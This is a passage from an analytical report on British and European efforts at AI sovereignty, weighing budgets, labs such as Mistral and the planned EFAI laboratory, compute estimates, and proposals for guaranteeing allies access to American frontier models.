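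The unit that screens foreign takeovers for security risks also moved, from the Cabinet Office to the business department. If an American company tried to buy another British AI lab like DeepMind, the officials reviewing the sale would work for a department whose main job is to promote investment and growth. They would still have to apply the same law but might face more pressure to approve the sale.

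The October Budget showed the new government's priorities more clearly. The table gives the main security and sovereignty items from techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a new laboratory | £165 million |
| UK AISI | £120 million |
| Centre for finding weaknesses that attackers could exploit | £70 million |
| First phase of a national cyber-defence network | £60 million |
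| Buying research and development from British AI companies | £80 million |
| Sovereign AI fund, for physical and industrial AI | £60 million |

The first four items come to £415 million and the last two to £140 million. The fund's money is for AI in things like robots and factories, so it won't pay for a British rival to Claude or GPT. techUK itself calls the sovereign AI money modest by global standards.

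In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Narayan warned against relying entirely on "technology built overseas". Yet the biosecurity initiative he was promoting will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than the government is putting in. This is a sensible way to get good models for urgent research, but it leaves the new laboratory dependent on two American suppliers.

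On 2 December Narayan announced the first two contracts under a £180 million programme to buy technology from British AI companies. Arondite will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, including at the front, and Doubleword will try to make the state's use of compute cheaper. The companies keep the intellectual property they create, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. The projects should make it easier for the government to use whatever models it has, but neither is a new frontier model. The contracts also give two young companies a customer, which may help them as much as an investment would.

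### Is the sovereignty debate dishonest?

Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister and Meta executive, called Britain's debate about sovereign AI "slightly dishonest" in an interview with Koopman (2026, *Nick Clegg dismisses UK's sovereign AI push as 'dishonest'*). He said that nobody in their right mind would train a large language model in Britain and that nobody does. He argued that energy is too expensive and that the government has sided with writers and musicians against AI developers on copyright. He thought the copyright decision was logical, but said it meant Britain would never attract the companies that train such models.

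Clegg sits on Nscale's board, so cheaper energy and looser copyright rules would benefit a company he helps to run. But OpenAI gave much the same reasons for pausing Stargate UK, and Nscale's biggest contract is in America. Clegg's claim that nobody trains such models in Britain came before Cosine's announcement. If Lumen is finished, it would be a counterexample, but it would hardly prove that Britain is a good place to train a model, because the government is supplying the compute.

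His criticism applies better to some of the slogans than to Kendall's speech. She asked for fewer excessive dependencies, which Britain could achieve without training a model as good as Claude. But a politician who calls Lumen a frontier model is promising something that its known resources don't support.

Hogarth, by contrast, has long regretted that Britain has no AI champion of its own. A British-owned frontier lab would let the government discuss access and military use with a company based in Britain instead of one that has to obey Washington first. But it would need the cheap power and huge data centres that Britain lacks, so Clegg's objections apply to such a lab even more than to Kendall's plan.

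Some people doubt that Britain needs a frontier model. The Hindustan Times article argues that the greatest profits will come from applications built on models, where Britain is strong, and that most of these applications don't need the newest model. It cites test data suggesting that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, offers about three-quarters of the performance of Fable 5 at less than a sixtieth of the cost. That performance would probably be enough for a company that summarises insurance claims.

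A company that sells security tests or coding tools could not make do with a weaker model, because its American competitors would use the better one and customers would notice. Key warns in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that if orders like June's became common, British companies that build on American models would always lag behind their American rivals.

British companies that use AI mostly get it from others. In June 2026, 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI, up from about 12% in 2023, according to official figures cited in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026). Of those, 45% used free software, 43% bought it ready-made and only 12% developed their own. Mike Bracken, who founded the government's digital service, says institutions usually lose sovereignty "one reasonable decision at a time".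 The figures are consistent with his warning but don't prove it, since a company that buys software may be able to change supplier within a week.

### Do foreign labs crowd out British ones?

Ross Taylor, an AI entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, argues that Britain's celebration of DeepMind held back domestic rivals, and that foreign labs compete with British companies for staff. If he is right, Britain's strategy of hosting American labs undermines its strategy of building its own model, because each new American office makes it harder for a company like Cosine to hire.

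Start-up figures are evidence against a broad version of this claim. Britain has Europe's largest cluster of American-owned labs, yet by mid-June its technology start-ups had raised over $14.5 billion in venture capital in 2026, more than start-ups in all the other major European markets combined. It also had 33 AI companies worth at least $1 billion, more than France, Germany and the Netherlands put together. Some of the money came because former DeepMind staff had founded companies such as Ineffable Intelligence.

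But Taylor's claim is mainly about companies that train large models, and most of those 33 companies do something else, such as driverless cars or video. France has fewer valuable AI companies than Britain but has Mistral, Europe's leading lab. This could be because DeepMind absorbed Britain's best model-builders, because British power was too expensive, or because investors preferred other kinds of company. A comparison of two countries can't separate these causes.

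The new offices will increase competition for staff, though perhaps less than one might expect from the headline numbers. If Anthropic fills all 800 places and keeps its current mix of staff, it will have about 240 researchers in London, 180 more than in April, while DeepMind already employs thousands of people. But a small lab may need only ten people who have trained a large model before, and Anthropic can afford to outbid it for all of them.

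Salaries would be a better test of whether foreign labs crowd out British ones. If they do, then when an American lab expands in London, pay for experienced researchers should rise faster there than in comparable cities, and start-ups should lose more of the people they try to hire. Nobody seems to have published such figures for Britain. The nearest evidence is from Synthesia, one of the country's largest generative-AI companies, which is opening offices in mainland Europe partly because it cannot hire fast enough at home. It blames steep visa fees, among other things, rather than American labs. If visas are the main constraint, lower fees would let both British and foreign labs hire more people. In June the government launched a scheme for foreign talent that is meant to help.

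Taylor's point about attention has more support. Ben Spencer, the opposition's technology spokesman, says British companies constantly tell him that the government ignores them and concentrates on "the big three". He has a political interest in saying so, but the government did spend part of the spring drafting offers to a company then worth $380 billion, while small companies complained about the number of regulators they had to satisfy. Shehadi reports that Ben Greenstone, a technology policy adviser, told an event at the think tank Onward about a space start-up that had to speak to eleven regulators.

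### What hosting lets Britain ask for

Britain controls several things that American labs want. It can change the taxes they pay and speed up visas for their foreign staff. Clarke says the government was working on new visa arrangements for American technology companies. UK AISI can also offer expert testing of unreleased models, which labs have found useful enough to accept voluntarily.

The government's most explicit bargain with data-centre operators is over electricity. Under the Data Centre Covenant in the October Budget, operators will get priority grid connections and, where necessary, permission to generate power on site. In return they must invest in local communities, create jobs and protect water supplies, according to CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*. John Healey, the chancellor, also wants to keep sensitive data from public services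 and the armed forces in Britain. Chapman (2026) points out in *UK Budget 2026* that priority for data centres must compete with the needs of other electricity users.

These conditions could apply almost as well to a warehouse as to an AI data centre. The covenant, as announced, includes no promise by operators to reserve chips for British researchers or to keep serving British hospitals during an international dispute. The government might have got such a promise in exchange for something scarce, such as a grid connection. It would have helped if a company wanted to reassign its chips to a richer customer, but not if the United States issued an export order, which the company would have to obey.

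Britain's other powers are awkward to use as threats. If it refused visas to Anthropic's researchers, Anthropic could hire them in Zurich instead, and Britain would lose the tax on their salaries. OpenAI also put pressure on Britain when it paused Stargate UK and named the policies it disliked. Since the reorganisation, the Cabinet Office has run UK AISI, while the business department reviews takeovers and local councils decide on buildings, so only the prime minister could easily combine these powers in one negotiation with a lab.

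None of these powers gives Britain a share of the profits, a copy of the weights or a say in who may use a model. The June order cut off Anthropic's British staff in London from their own company's newest models. As Key puts it, no new office in King's Cross "counters an Americans-only order". A data centre in Essex would not have helped either, because the order covered any destination outside the United States. The Tech Prosperity Deal, a British-American agreement meant to increase cooperation on technology, was on hold at the time.

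Key sees advantages for Britain in belonging to the Five Eyes and in being outside the EU, which lets it negotiate its own arrangements with Washington on chips and models. But these advantages come from diplomacy, and Britain would have them even if there were no American labs in London. Key also warns that American companies may hire fewer people in London if such orders become common. An engineer barred from her employer's best model for months can't do much to improve it, so the company would have good reason to give the job to an American in San Francisco.

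## European coalitions to build frontier AI

Within a week of the June order, France and Germany called for European AI sovereignty at a technology fair in Paris (Euronews, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026). By December there were four main European projects with different aims. The French company Mistral already sells models. The German government wants to help found new frontier labs by 2030. Eight large companies plan to build data centres, design chips and put AI into factories. Seven states are setting up a research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which does not aim to match today's chatbots.

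### Mistral

Mistral is the European lab nearest the frontier, though its best model has fewer than half of Google's points in the October ranking. Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind, founded it in Paris in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. It is valued at €21 billion and expects at least €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

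Mistral's revenue is large for a three-year-old company but very small for a frontier lab. Anthropic will pay Nscale an average of $7.5 billion a year under their contract, and Mistral's entire revenue would cover about two months of that. According to the Romanian news site DCNews, Mensch told Politico that Europe has enough talent but has a "balance-sheet problem", meaning that it lacks the capital and compute to train advanced models and build companies that can compete at scale.

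In October Mistral presented Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", as the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026). Open weights make Large 4 more useful to other Europeans than a closed French model, which would only shift their dependence from Washington to Paris. But customers who can run the model themselves have less reason to pay Mistral for it, so the company has to earn much of its money from adapting models to customers' work and running them on customers' behalf.

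Manufacturers are its largest market. They use its models for tasks from designing aircraft to reducing the time that machines stand idle, and Mensch names Airbus and ASML among his partners. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025. (The partnership with Helsing covers military equipment.)

Mistral's independence is limited because its investors include Nvidia and other American firms, and it trains on Nvidia's chips. But France is better placed to keep Mistral than Britain was to keep DeepMind in 2014, because French rules on foreign investment have covered AI research since before Mistral existed. A minister could therefore review and block a sale to Google.

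### Germany's plan for new laboratories

In November the German government presented a plan to turn Germany into a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030. Industrial AI is one of its main goals. The plan also says Germany should help found at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030.

The wording suggests new labs, so Mistral presumably would not count. With a target of three, one failure wouldn't end the effort, and researchers who disliked one employer could move to another without leaving Europe. But Europe's leading lab is already short of money and chips, and three more would compete for the same researchers and electricity. A government could also meet the target without any of the labs producing a good model.

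Mensch welcomed the ambition but said there was no such thing as a national AI strategy and that Europe needed a common one. His company would gain from a strategy that directed money from all 27 EU members to the strongest existing lab. But he is probably right about the money, since even the larger European sums are small compared with what one American company spends.

### The eight-company alliance

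On 2 December Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, chaired a summit in Paris for eight companies that call themselves the Tech Creators: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The companies signed the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) with the leaders of France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and Finland. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*, which translates much of the text into Romanian, also lists Croatia's prime minister among the signatories.

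Only one of the five projects in the declaration would directly help anyone train a frontier model. It is a European "hyperscaler", a cloud company with data centres big enough to compete with American and Chinese ones. Mistral and ASML are to develop it.

The second project is a centre for designing chips, backed by BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML. Libnanews' *IA industrielle* explains the reasoning. A carmaker and a maker of factory machines buy different chips, but both need them to be reliable, last for years and use little power. If they agree on common requirements, designers can see how many chips they might sell, which matters because most of the cost of a design comes before the first sale. A €200 million design adds €200 to the price of each chip if customers buy a million, and €20 if they buy ten million.

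These chips would go into cars, aircraft, robots and weapons. They are not the kind used to train large models, so the European cloud company would presumably still fill its data centres with American-designed chips. The declaration names no factory site, so chips designed in Munich might still be made outside Europe.

The other three projects apply AI to particular industries. One would build AI agents into industrial software to carry out and check steps in design and production. Another is a network of sensors and communications equipment for watching airspace and protecting important infrastructure. In the last, Airbus and Mistral would work together to speed up the design, certification and production of aircraft with lower emissions. BMW, Mistral and Siemens also plan models for designing vehicles and simulating safety tests, according to HotNews' *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă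 europenii*.

The signatories estimate the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035. That would be a little under 1% of the EU economy, which is large but not absurd for companies of this size. The estimate depends on all the projects succeeding, and the declaration includes no breakdown by company or investment amounts. Macron said the partners had not yet set budgets or timetables. They also have to decide how to share the costs and which customers will commit to using the computing power or buying the chips.

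The eight companies could fund a substantial project. They employ about 958,000 people and spend around €40 billion a year on research and development, according to Digi24's *Opt giganți industriali se aliază pentru a câștiga cursa AI*. Most of that money is already assigned to work such as developing next year's cars or the next generation of chip-printing machines. At the summit, another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total.

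In return the companies want easier access to capital, faster building permits, affordable energy, simpler rules and more government purchases of European technology. The purchases may matter most to a new cloud company, which needs large customers before it can borrow money for data centres. A ministry that signs a ten-year contract gives the lender some assurance, but it risks spending more of taxpayers' money on a worse service.

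In a less noticed passage of the declaration, the governments commit to coordinating their approach to trade and export controls in dealings with their main partners. This matters most for ASML's machines. If the Dutch government had to bargain over them alone, Washington could put pressure on one small country. A common position would be harder to break, though the governments do not say in the declaration what they would ask for or withhold.

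### How EFAI would work

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched EFAI on the same day, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It is separate from the eight-company alliance and has a different purpose. It would fund research that needs more computing power than a university has but is too far from becoming a product to attract most investors.

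EFAI will consist of a consortium and a non-profit company. The states are forming the consortium under an EU legal form for shared digital infrastructure, and it will pool time on their public supercomputers. Other states can join it later. The consortium will own shares in the company, which will be the laboratory. The company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

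A researcher in Warsaw who wants to test a new way to train robots would therefore apply to the laboratory rather than to seven ministries. If the laboratory approved her project, it would give her computing hours from the common pool, perhaps on a machine in Finland. The states would also own the laboratory, so a foreign company could not buy it, as Google bought DeepMind, unless they agreed to sell.

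An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's director, its first research topics and the rules for sharing public computing time. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network and Menna El-Assady of the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that Piotr Sankowski, who runs the Polish research institute IDEAS, is also a member.

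The founders want the laboratory to study new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific discovery and models of the physical world. A model of the physical world predicts what happens next in a scene, such as whether a stack of boxes will fall if a robot pulls out the bottom one. Such a model could let engineers try thousands of movements in simulation before risking a real machine.

A good argument for this choice is that a laboratory with limited computing power can't win by building a bigger version of what OpenAI has, but important ideas have sometimes needed very little computing power. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the basic network design behind today's chatbots. They trained their largest version on eight chips in three and a half days, or 672 chip-hours. EFAI's planned annual supply would be almost 150,000 times as many chip-hours, on much faster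 chips.

Because Google had published the transformer, OpenAI could use it to build ChatGPT with Microsoft's money and data centres. EFAI also intends to practise open science. If its researchers find and publish a better design, American and Chinese labs could be training large models on it within months, while Europe was still looking for the chips. The founders hope that start-ups will grow out of the laboratory's work, but they have not yet decided how to license its results and models. Strict licences would help those start-ups but disadvantage universities and companies outside the project.

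EFAI is still being set up. In December neither of its two bodies existed and the laboratory had no director. The seven states were only considering supplying computing time, and each has to follow its own national procedure before joining the consortium. According to the Paris declaration, EFAI is expected to start work by the end of 2026. Libnanews gives the second quarter of 2027, which looks more realistic.

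### Who is paying for EFAI

The French government values the resources for EFAI's first phase at over €1 billion, of which private partners have promised €800 million over five years. The founding partners include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl supermarkets. Super Express attributes the whole sum to these two companies, while Libnanews says the announcement does not break it down.

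The €800 million includes computing time and help from engineers as well as money, and the founders have not said how much cash the laboratory will get. The pledges come to €160 million a year. At a total annual cost of €250,000 per employee, the laboratory could employ 320 people if half of that were cash, but only 64 if a tenth were. Contributions in kind are also hard to value, because a company that donates time on its own chips can count that time at list price even if the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

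AMD has good commercial reasons to take part. Most AI researchers write their programs for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt them to use AMD's. A laboratory where researchers learn on AMD's machines would make the company's products easier to sell. AMD is already doing well in Europe. Rißka reports in *LUMI AI Factory* that it will supply the processors for the LUMI AI Factory, a €387.8 million public supercomputer that should start work in 2027. He calls this AMD's second big European order, after one for a French machine.

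AMD, an American company, also seems an odd founder for a project that Macron presents as sovereign. It will not control the laboratory, since the states' consortium will be the shareholder. But an order like the one in June could stop AMD from supplying chips or engineers. The laboratory would still keep its staff, its results and the machines already installed in Europe.

### What 100 million GPU-hours can do

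The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU is the kind of chip that trains AI models, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400.

The states would thus provide the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running day and night all year, half the number planned for the stalled data centre at Loughton. In the United States, xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 chips and doubled the number within months. EFAI's whole supply would be about a ninth of what xAI started with more than two years earlier.

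This is still a large amount for research. If ten teams shared the hours equally, each could use more than 1,100 chips, far more than almost any university group can get.

Training one large model would be harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and need to sit close together on a very fast network. Meta reported that it used about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open-weight model of 2024. With chips of the same speed, EFAI could repeat that run in just under four months if all 11,400 were in one place. If each of the seven countries kept an equal share at home, the largest single group would have about 1,600 chips, and the run would take more than two years. The model would be out of date before it was finished. (Newer chips are faster, but the best models of 2026 almost certainly needed far more computing than Llama 3.1.)

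The founders have not said which machines will supply the 100 million computing hours or how the states will divide them. Until they do, it is unclear whether the hours would let the laboratory train a fairly large model or run many small experiments. EFAI's stated research topics mostly need small experiments, at least at first.

If Alphabet spends the full $205 billion it planned for infrastructure in 2026, it will spend €160 million, a year of EFAI's private support, about every eight hours. This comparison overstates the gap in research spending, because much of Alphabet's money goes on serving search users and cloud customers, which EFAI won't have to do. But even if Alphabet spent only 1% of the total on experiments, that would be more than ten times what EFAI's partners have promised per year.

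### Other public money, and where the chips come from

The EU and its members have announced several larger programmes, which would support industry and computing more generally.

| Programme | Announced sum | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF), to buy stakes in technology companies | €50 billion | The Commission is still preparing it |
| Seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres | €10 billion of public money | Winning bidders due in early 2027 |
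| IPCEI-AI, an industrial AI project of 19 EU states | Over €10 billion | Announced in September |

The STEF figure comes from ABC Color's *Europa se fija 5 proyectos de acelerón tecnológico* (2026), the computing centres figure from eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, and the IPCEI-AI figure from Krempl's *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (2026). Adding these figures together would be a mistake because they mix subsidies with investments and may count some of the money twice.

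STEF is the most interesting of these for ownership because a fund that holds shares can vote on a sale and takes part of the profit if the company succeeds, whereas a subsidy doesn't stop founders from selling. STEF could also give a young lab the alternative to an American buyer that DeepMind lacked in 2014. Macron supports the fund, but it has not been created, and AI would have to share it with chips and satellite communications.

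The computing centres are further along. Construction should begin in 2027, and the chosen sites should be running within 18 months of the contracts, which would be the second half of 2028 if all goes well. Europe would then have more compute under its own governments' authority.

The centres' chips will still be largely American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the centres, and no European company sells a chip that could replace Nvidia's best ones for training a frontier model. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in Paris that Europe has the three things it needs for the AI race: advanced chips, engineering experience and good industrial data. Her claim about chips is true only of parts of the supply chain, such as ASML's machines.

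Still, depending on foreign chips is less dangerous than depending on foreign models. If Washington stopped chip exports to Europe, the chips already installed would keep working, though they would slowly fall behind and spare parts would run out. European governments would have months or years to negotiate, whereas they had no time when Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June.

### Mensch against the September consensus

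In September the EU's leaders favoured building applications on foreign models over trying to develop frontier models in Europe. As in the British debate, the attraction is that others pay for the training while local companies profit from the applications. Europe similarly profited from the internet without owning most of the large platforms.

Mensch calls this a "complete trap". In a column for Le Monde, which ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises, he argues that the comparison with the internet is wrong. Nobody owned the protocols the internet runs on, so no company could withdraw them from a website it disliked. A closed AI model has an owner, who can raise the price, retire the version an application depends on or cut off access without notice. The model also determines much of what the application can do. A German company's program for diagnosing faults in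 wind turbines, for example, couldn't reason about an unfamiliar fault if the model behind it couldn't.

The June order supports his concern about access. His concerns about prices and versions are ordinary business risks, which a company can reduce by designing its product to work with several models. Our turbine company could switch to a rival model in a day or two if its product only wrote reports. If the product controlled the turbines, the company would have to test it all over again, and Europe hopes to lead in this sort of industrial use.

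Mensch's argument is much weaker against open-weight models, because the turbine company could keep its own copy of a Chinese one. He answers that China, like the United States, may restrict AI exports. But if China stopped its companies from publishing new weights, existing copies would go out of date slowly, and European companies would have time to prepare.

Mensch has an interest in the outcome, since Mistral would be the first candidate for any money Europe spent on models, but that doesn't make him wrong. His own company both trains models and earns most of its money by applying them in industry. It is harder to say whether Europe would get more independence from a model well behind the frontier than from a good foreign one it can keep.

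### Ecosia's choice

Ecosia, a German search engine, replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones after deciding that Mistral's did not meet its needs. Its chief executive said the change halved its costs and improved overall performance.

Politico's interviewer asked Mensch whether companies should accept a higher price or lower quality for sovereignty. He replied that there was no compromise between competitiveness, quality and sovereignty. Ecosia did face such a compromise, because it had a European supplier and found a foreign supplier that was cheaper and better.

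Ecosia is only one customer, so its decision doesn't prove that Mistral is losing the market, and an aircraft maker with secret designs has more reason than a search engine to prefer a European supplier. But the decision shows why a sovereignty policy can't rely on goodwill. Each company gains by choosing the cheaper model, while everybody benefits from having a European lab in a crisis, including companies that never paid for it. This is the usual argument for public funding or purchasing. It justifies paying Mistral extra to stay in business, but it doesn't establish how much, and a company with guaranteed customers may feel less pressure to improve.

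The leaders of all 27 EU countries were due to hold their first session devoted to AI in Dublin the week after Mensch spoke. Leaders do not adopt formal conclusions at informal meetings, so this one could not commit any money. The Paris declaration supports developing frontier models in Europe, which goes further than the September position. But only five or six of the 27 governments signed it, and most of its projects are still applications.

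### The €18 billion and €115 billion estimates

The two sides also disagree about the cost. The EU's upper estimate for sovereign AI is €18 billion, while a study commissioned by CCIA Europe put the possible cost at €115 billion over ten years. CCIA Europe is a trade body whose members are mostly American technology companies, which would lose business if Europeans bought from European suppliers instead.

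That is a reason to examine the higher figure carefully, but the lower one also comes from an interested party, because the EU has to persuade its members to pay. Official estimates of large technology projects have often turned out too low. Dario Maisto, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, mentions costs that are easy to leave out, such as slower adoption of AI because of a skills shortage.

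Spread over ten years, €115 billion is €11.5 billion a year, or about 0.06% of the EU's economic output. Europe could afford that if its governments thought the risk serious enough. But the ten-year total is well below what Alphabet planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone. If the higher estimate is roughly right, Europe could buy a good deal of protection against another order like the one in June, but it probably still wouldn't have a model as good as Google's.

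## Proposals to guarantee allies a share of frontier AI

European governments therefore need either some assurance that they can keep using American models, or partners to help them build an alternative. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* finds that existing transatlantic institutions handle dialogue and joint research reasonably well. But they have not produced a formal, lasting AI partnership that would partly protect each side from short-term political disputes.

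Several writers have proposed ways to guarantee allies a share of frontier AI. In some plans, an ally would join an American project or keep a copy of an American model within its borders. In others, it would build a model with other middle-sized countries or rely on published rules about who gets access.

### Aschenbrenner's wartime alliance

The best-known early proposal came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about 2030. He expected the US government to take charge of its development between 2026 and 2028 in what he called "The Project", perhaps through a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies.

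He wanted two groups of countries around it. The inner group, "a tighter alliance of democracies", would develop superintelligence together. He wrote that it "might look like the Quebec Agreement", the secret 1943 pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

In Aschenbrenner's proposal, Britain would contribute "Deepmind", Japan and South Korea the chip supply chain, and NATO and other core democratic allies a "broader industrial base". NATO's members would therefore be suppliers, and he gives the alliance itself no part in running the project.

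He says less about what the allies would receive. They would provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence, but he doesn't mention a vote, a share of the computing time or a right to copy the model. He wants the data centres in the United States and the core infrastructure under American control. An ally that disagreed with Washington could withdraw its contribution, but the United States would still have the computers and the model weights.

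The outer group would be larger and include some non-democracies. Its members would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and get a promise that the coalition would not use it offensively against them. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. Aschenbrenner compares this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bargain would be risky for these members, because a country that had given up its own project would have no alternative if the Americans stopped sharing.

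Britain's place in the inner group is also weaker than it looks. If Google joined The Project, the United States would get Gemini and Google's chips without needing Britain's agreement. Britain could bargain only over the researchers in London.

Dubach wrote in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that no coalition of this kind had formed by May 2026. He found that most of the technical predictions he examined had held up better than the political ones. In June, the heads of three labs asked G7 leaders for a similar arrangement.

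### What Britain got from the Quebec Agreement

The agreement is a worrying model for allies, because Britain lost most of what it had promised within five years.

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in work on the atomic bomb. Its government concluded in 1941 that a bomb was possible, but an American committee ignored the British report for months. By 1943 the American effort was far larger, and Churchill accepted a junior role in it. British scientists went to work in the United States, and each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Churchill also gave up any claim to the industrial profits of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair. In 1944 he and Roosevelt also promised full cooperation after the war.

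Both agreements were secret. After Roosevelt died in 1945, American officials could not find their copy of the second, and few members of Congress knew that either existed. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right of consent.

Britain built its own atomic bomb with the help of scientists who had worked on the American one, and tested it in 1952. It tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed cooperation with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, which in practice meant Britain, and the two governments signed a defence agreement that is still in force. Britain met the condition only because it had spent ten years working on nuclear weapons without American help. The launch of Sputnik,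 the first Soviet satellite, had also made the American government keener to work with allies.

An AI pact could fail in the same way. A president might promise Britain access to American models, and Congress or the next president might take it away, especially if the promise was secret or had no legal force. A public treaty would be harder to abandon, though a president could still withdraw from it.

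British researchers in a joint AI project would take their knowledge home, as Britain's Manhattan Project scientists did, but it would go out of date much faster. The bomb Britain tested in 1952 was similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki seven years earlier, and was still devastating. A language model from 2019 is useless for the work governments now care about.

Models also differ from bombs in how quickly an ally can lose access and how quickly it can use a copy. In 1946 the United States could only stop sending Britain new information, but it can now cut off an ally's access to a remotely hosted model the same day. A country with a copy of the weights and enough chips, however, can run the model at once, whereas Britain would have needed years to make the plutonium for a bomb even with complete drawings.

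### A copy on the ally's own machines

In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm proposes giving allies copies of frontier models for national-security work. The American labs would work with each country's AI security institute to install the models on computers inside the country that have no connection to outside networks. These computers would run the same models the US government uses and get new versions within a few weeks of release. For ordinary office work, Grimm recommends that governments buy from several suppliers.

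He thinks the security institutes are the right channel because they already deal with the labs and, if well run, employ people who understand frontier models. An ally would have to pay those people properly, hire them quickly and accept foreigners, as UK AISI does. It would also have to buy chips and pay for the models.

Grimm argues that the alternative, requiring governments to buy European AI, would cost more and protect them less. He writes that Mistral's Medium 3.5 performed worse than one of OpenAI's smallest models and cost fourteen times as much. He calculates that a combined $3 billion a year from three large governments would equal only 6% of Anthropic's revenue at the time, too little to let Mistral catch up.

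Grimm wrote on about 9 June, the day after Germany announced that it would set up a security institute. Three days later the Commerce Department's order cut off even UK AISI, the institute he had used as an example for the others. A copy on domestic machines would have kept working after the order, so the machines are the more valuable half of his plan.

Grimm compares his plan to Trident, Britain's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. Britain builds the submarines and warheads, and its prime minister can order a launch without American permission. The missiles come from a pool shared with the US Navy, which maintains them in Georgia. If the Americans ended their support, Britain could still fire the missiles it had, but the force would gradually decay.

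An ally could use a domestic copy of a model independently but would depend on the United States to maintain it, as Britain does with its Trident missiles. The missiles last for decades, but a model for finding software flaws may be well behind attackers' tools within a year. The US government could therefore do serious harm just by delaying an update, which would give it much more influence over an ally's AI than over its missiles.

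### NATO's nuclear sharing

NATO's older nuclear-sharing arrangement gives allies less control than Trident gives Britain. The United States keeps nuclear bombs, about 100 by outside estimates, at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American troops guard the bombs, which have coded locks. Some host countries supply aircraft and train their own pilots to drop the bombs. Every NATO member except France belongs to a group that discusses nuclear policy. A host can refuse to let its aircraft take part, but nobody can use an American bomb unless the US president releases it.

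The American labs could build a similar system for AI. A lab could put an encrypted model in a Dutch military data centre, with a key that expires every month unless the Americans renew it. Dutch staff would run the model, and a NATO committee would discuss what it should be used for. The US government might accept this more readily than Grimm's plan, because the Dutch could not keep using the model if the United States objected.

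It would serve the Dutch poorly, however. The bombs are supposed to deter an attack without anyone using them, so an American veto does a host country little harm in peacetime. A model is useful only when people use it, perhaps thousands of times a day, and an expired key would stop that work at once. The United States can also count its bombs and fly them home, as it did from Greece, but it could not be sure of recovering every copy of a model's weights if somebody defeated the encryption and copied them.

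NATO's committee might still be worth copying. If allies agreed in advance how to use a model for defence and how to handle a dangerous flaw in it, they would at least know whom to contact before an order like the one in June.

### A joint laboratory of middle powers

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who work on AI governance with Uppsala University in Sweden, want middle-sized countries to build frontier models together. They think a country like Sweden otherwise has to choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind economically and militarily. The partnership they propose would begin with a few countries and grow as its institutions matured. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity, researchers and finance, while other members contributed chips or specialised data.

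Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's models and a say in how it trains and controls them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey care about influence as much as access, because using somebody else's model gives a country no say over its safety. They admit that a group of democracies would not automatically be more careful than a private lab.

The plan relies on distributed training, a fairly new technique that doesn't require all the chips to be close together. Each data centre trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes.

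Two sites connected at 100 gigabits a second would need about a minute to exchange a model that fills 800 gigabytes. If a training step takes ten seconds, the sites would spend most of their time waiting if they exchanged after every step, but only a little over 1% of it if they exchanged after every 500 steps.

Distributed training lets countries combine only the chips they already have. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's working AI compute at about a tenth of America's and expect a large gap until at least 2030. They say nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. Partners such as Japan and Canada would help, but the first models would probably still be behind the American ones.

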